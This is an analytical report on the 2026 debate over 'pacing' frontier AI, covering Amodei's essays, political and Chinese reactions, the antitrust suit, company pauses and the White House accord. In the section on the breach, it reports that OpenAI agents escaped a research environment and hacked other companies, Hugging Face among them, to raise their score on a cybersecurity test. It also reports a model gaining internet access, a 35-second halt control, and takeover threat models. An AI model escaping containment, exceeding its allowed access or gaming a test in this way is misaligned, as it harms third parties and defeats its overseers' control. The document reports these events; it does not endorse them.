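| February 2026 | Anthropic's limits on military use | Kept under pressure | Democratic values; unreliable models | Autocracies, as a reason to supply the military |
| April 2026 | Oversight by Anthropic's trust | Strengthened | None in the change log | None |

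In four of the five cases above where a company loosened a safety framework, it cited other developers, and in the fifth it named no rival. Companies that loosened limits on military use usually cited foreign states or said nothing about rivals. One explanation is that a pause mainly lets a company's commercial competitors gain on it, whereas a ban on weapons work loses it a government customer that cares about China. Another is that companies choose the rival that suits the audience. Google published its revised safety framework and its post about removing the weapons pledge on the same day, and only the post about weapons said that democracies should lead.

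## The 2026 call to slow AI development and the answers to it

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive asked the AI industry to slow down. Within two days President Trump rejected the idea, saying America had to stay ahead of China. Safety appeals and race arguments usually appear in separate documents for separate audiences, but this time people used both to argue about the same proposal.

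### A breach, a petition and a resignation

The call followed a security failure at OpenAI. During the summer, hundreds of the company's AI agents broke out of a research environment and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. On 30 July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that, according to Altman, the breach had forced OpenAI to pause model training. Semafor reported only that OpenAI had stopped training the model involved.

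OpenAI and Anthropic both backed a petition, signed by 1,224 AI workers, that called for regulation to "pace the frontier". Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, at first because he did not want a few institutions to control superintelligence. In his August essay, he turned to national rivalry, warning that delaying American models by even a month could put the country's leadership at risk.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote in a post that the two American companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". The post was viewed 172 million times, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026).

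### What Amodei proposed

Four days later, on 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. The other was the OpenAI breach. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

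He thought calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Under "pacing", companies would keep training and improving their models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had.

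His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress. Some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

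Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, giving evaluators access. Evaluators can report that a company is moving too fast, but their access does not slow it down. The other two steps could slow development, but both depended on competitors and governments.

### How China limits the slowdown

Amodei wrote that any slowdown by American companies should be "limited by the lead" they held over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. He argued that if American companies slowed by more than their lead, Chinese projects would overtake them and either take the same risks with alignment or gain the means to dominate democracies militarily. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes the "limited by the lead" passage and accuses Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War.

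American developers can slow down only by the length of their lead before Chinese developers catch up. If the Americans are six months ahead and both sides would otherwise progress at the same rate, they lose the whole lead by taking 18 months over work they could have done in 12. Anthropic had estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead, and Amodei wanted an extra year or two. Unless the lead was much longer than several months, the rest of that time had to come from slowing China down or reaching an agreement with it.

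Amodei's essay about slowing AI also called for tougher restrictions on China, because each month added to the lead would give democracies another month to spend on safety. He wanted Washington to stop sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation.

He also said that any international agreement would have to be highly verifiable, or so narrow that cheating would not be catastrophic, according to The Patriot Post's *AI* (2026). He told CBS that he did not know whether a shared speed limit was possible, because the military advantage of being ahead was so great, but that countries should try, according to 观察者网's *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from a nationalist Chinese news site. The article also says that Amodei wanted any near-term global slowdown to protect the lead of America and its allies. That condition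 is stricter than "limited by the lead", because democracies could not use up a lead that they had to keep.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei never explains what kind of lead he means. America could have the best model for mathematics while China uses more AI in its factories, and without a way to measure the lead, nobody can work out how much slowing the limit allows. Bauschard agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues. He also accuses Amodei of treating AI as uncontrollable when discussing safety and as an obedient tool when discussing China. This accusation is a little unfair, because the passage he quotes covers both the possibility that Chinese developers lose control of AI and the possibility that they keep it.

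### Altman, Musk and Hassabis

Three competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), who had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown, wrote, "Dario is right". Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the details needed work but the direction was correct.

*Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman also promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. The Patriot Post credits Musk and Hassabis with the same promise, but neither of the posts that Mok reproduces mentions evaluators. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he thought the shift towards safety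 was worth its drawbacks because it would maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly.

A slowdown could also benefit the companies commercially. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives encourage a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He doubts that the industry should police itself. A general slowdown could help preserve Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, though this would not explain why OpenAI supported one. Altman may have wanted a faster competitor to slow down, or the breach may have frightened him as much as he said.

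### Washington's answer

Trump replied on 13 September, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026, *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation*). He said the government could put up guardrails, but that "negative forces" were warning about things that would not happen.

In a post the next day, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He said his administration already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, and described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed* (Chitwood, 2026) quotes the post.

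David Sacks made an argument that did not depend on China. He said OpenAI and Anthropic could slow down by themselves if they really thought their models were dangerous, and that giving up some performance for reliability was good business anyway. He missed the reason for Amodei's second step, which was that a company slowing down alone can lose customers and influence to less careful competitors. But Sacks was right that companies could act without a new law, and OpenAI had already paused some of its training in August.

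In the essay, Amodei agreed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's warning that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to America and the world. The two sides therefore shared the main premise of the democratic-lead argument. Amodei thought America's lead was large enough to give up some of it for safety, while Trump wanted to keep all of it.

### "Containment" and "a gift to China"

Some American and British critics thought Amodei's plan would help Beijing. In *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) sided with Trump. The Patriot Post took Amodei's safety warning seriously but objected that America would have to hold back before it knew whether China would do the same. It also argued that export controls would gain little time, because China could smuggle chips, rent computing power abroad or steal models.

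Amodei's limit partly addresses this, since it would end the slowdown before Chinese developers caught up. But the limit only works if Americans know how large their lead is. If they believed it was nine months when it was really three, they could lose it without noticing, and an unreleased Chinese model would make that mistake more likely.

Chinese state media described the same plan as an attempt to contain China. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) quotes an expert who called Amodei's rhetoric "hostile" and "groundless". According to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026), Global Times carried remarks by China's commerce ministry calling the essay proof that America was seeking "technological hegemony". Stan notes that the ministry was treating a chief executive's personal essay as though it were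 White House policy.

Amodei wanted to slow China down and widen the American lead, so "containment" was a fair description of part of the plan. Xiang Ligang, a researcher interviewed by Global Times, pointed out that Amodei asked for restrictions against China while accepting that pacing AI development would eventually require its cooperation. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

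Most of these criticisms concern chips, computing power and commercial motives. That fits China's earlier behaviour, since its push to make its own chips was a response to export controls more than to speeches. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, focused on language, arguing that once people describe AI as deciding national security and the future of civilisation, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" instead of an ordinary business. If officials in both countries think this way, each side will find it harder to accept that the other's companies are only competing for customers, but Liu gave no evidence that officials had changed their minds.

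*Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option. A halt would be a stronger measure than the one Amodei proposed in his essay.

### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, September 2026). A day earlier, Mok had said that the executives' posts "almost seem coordinated", though he also thought that their concern about safety was real.

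Amodei had foreseen that antitrust law could be an obstacle and asked the US government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each company can admit outside evaluators without consulting its competitors, so antitrust law matters most for agreements about the pace of development. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance without an exemption would leave companies with some legal risk if they agreed to limit their pace, regardless of the government's views on China.

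### The pauses, the summit and the accord

OpenAI paused some of its work before and after Amodei's essay. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, training in which models learn from rewards, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access.

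OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed the September pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. These changes are specific, but the account of them is OpenAI's own.

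Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit that same month. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. The hotline could help each government learn about accidents sooner, but it does not limit how fast either country develops AI. Trump agreed to cooperate with China on safety less than three weeks after saying that only China was happy about the campaign against AI.

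On 29 September, companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Amodei wrote that the accord advocated industry-wide steps similar to his proposal for evaluators.

Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Neither deadline requires a company to slow down, though an auditor may find problems that lead it to.

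| Date in 2026 | What happened | Word, promise or change | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18 August | OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks | Change in conduct, temporary | OpenAI's announcement |
| 12 September | Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorse pacing | Words | Their own posts |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises access for evaluators; OpenAI says it will match this | Promise, which Anthropic has begun to keep | Anthropic's own account in November |
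| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses its most capable models' training and evaluation | Change in conduct, temporary | OpenAI's own account |
| Late September | United States and China take steps towards an incident hotline | Government commitment | White House announcement |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House accord | Voluntary promise | First deadlines are 31 December and 31 January |
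| Late November | Anthropic delays its next training run by at least six weeks | Change in conduct, temporary | Anthropic's announcement |
| 30 November | Amodei outlines a federal law | Proposal | His essay |

### Amodei's November sequel

Amodei published a sequel on 30 November that turned the September plan into an outline for federal law, with five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. Speed limits would prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop their successors without meaningful human oversight. The fifth principle was to pace frontier development. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of authoritarian states.

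He wanted federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also said that companies meeting this minimum should still be open to lawsuits for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him on both points and agrees. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, had criticised Anthropic earlier in the year for dropping its promise to pause.

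According to Mowshowitz, Amodei answered the objection about China by saying that America was far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and had other ways to restrain China. He backed three bills, including the Chip Security Act. Amodei used the American lead as a reason to accept regulation, while most companies and politicians had used the race to argue against it.

Anthropic also took what Amodei called first steps towards following these principles voluntarily. It had started working with embedded evaluators and had delayed its next training run, giving up some speed. Amodei hoped to formalise these steps over time, but until then Anthropic could reverse them.

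In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who writes for the AI Futures Project, welcomed the essay but thought making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He wanted to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America was serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

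That fallback is close to Amodei's September position. The two differ on what America should do before it knows China's answer, and on how much safety a year or two would add. On 7 December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Amodei still warned against America delaying alone.

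### Did race arguments block binding limits?

The essay's supporters obtained voluntary commitments but no federal law that limits the pace of AI development. Trump cited the race with China when he rejected a slowdown, and then accepted an accord that relies on internal teams and auditors. This is what one would expect if race arguments mainly defeat measures that slow development. His administration could ask for audits without giving up any of the US lead over China, but limiting the pace of development would put some of that lead at risk.

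Officials had other reasons to oppose binding rules, though. Trump thought the warnings were exaggerated and that the government already had enough power over AI companies. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that some of his allies called the companies' concerns self-serving. The administration had opposed strict regulation since its first day, and Congress was already deadlocked. Given these other reasons, Trump's remarks can't show that he would have accepted a speed limit if China had been far behind.

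An offer from China to accept verifiable limits would be a better test. Someone who opposes a slowdown only because of China should then become more willing to consider one, while someone who thinks the dangers are imaginary should not. The summit showed that Trump would cooperate on reporting incidents, but such reporting doesn't slow either country down. Private records of how officials discussed the accord would also help, especially if they showed that officials had considered and rejected a binding version.

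The pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. OpenAI stopped some of its most important work while Anthropic and Google were close rivals, and Anthropic later delayed a training run while OpenAI was close. OpenAI attributed its September pause to a failure in its own containment, which a company has reason to fix even if it cares only about its reputation and legal liability. Neither company had to withdraw products that customers were already paying for.

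The pauses were also short. OpenAI's August and September pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, much less than even a lead of several months over China. The year or two that Amodei wanted for alignment is roughly 9 to 17 times as long as Anthropic's minimum delay of six weeks. None of the companies has tried stopping for that long, and one that did would probably fall behind its American competitors unless they stopped too.
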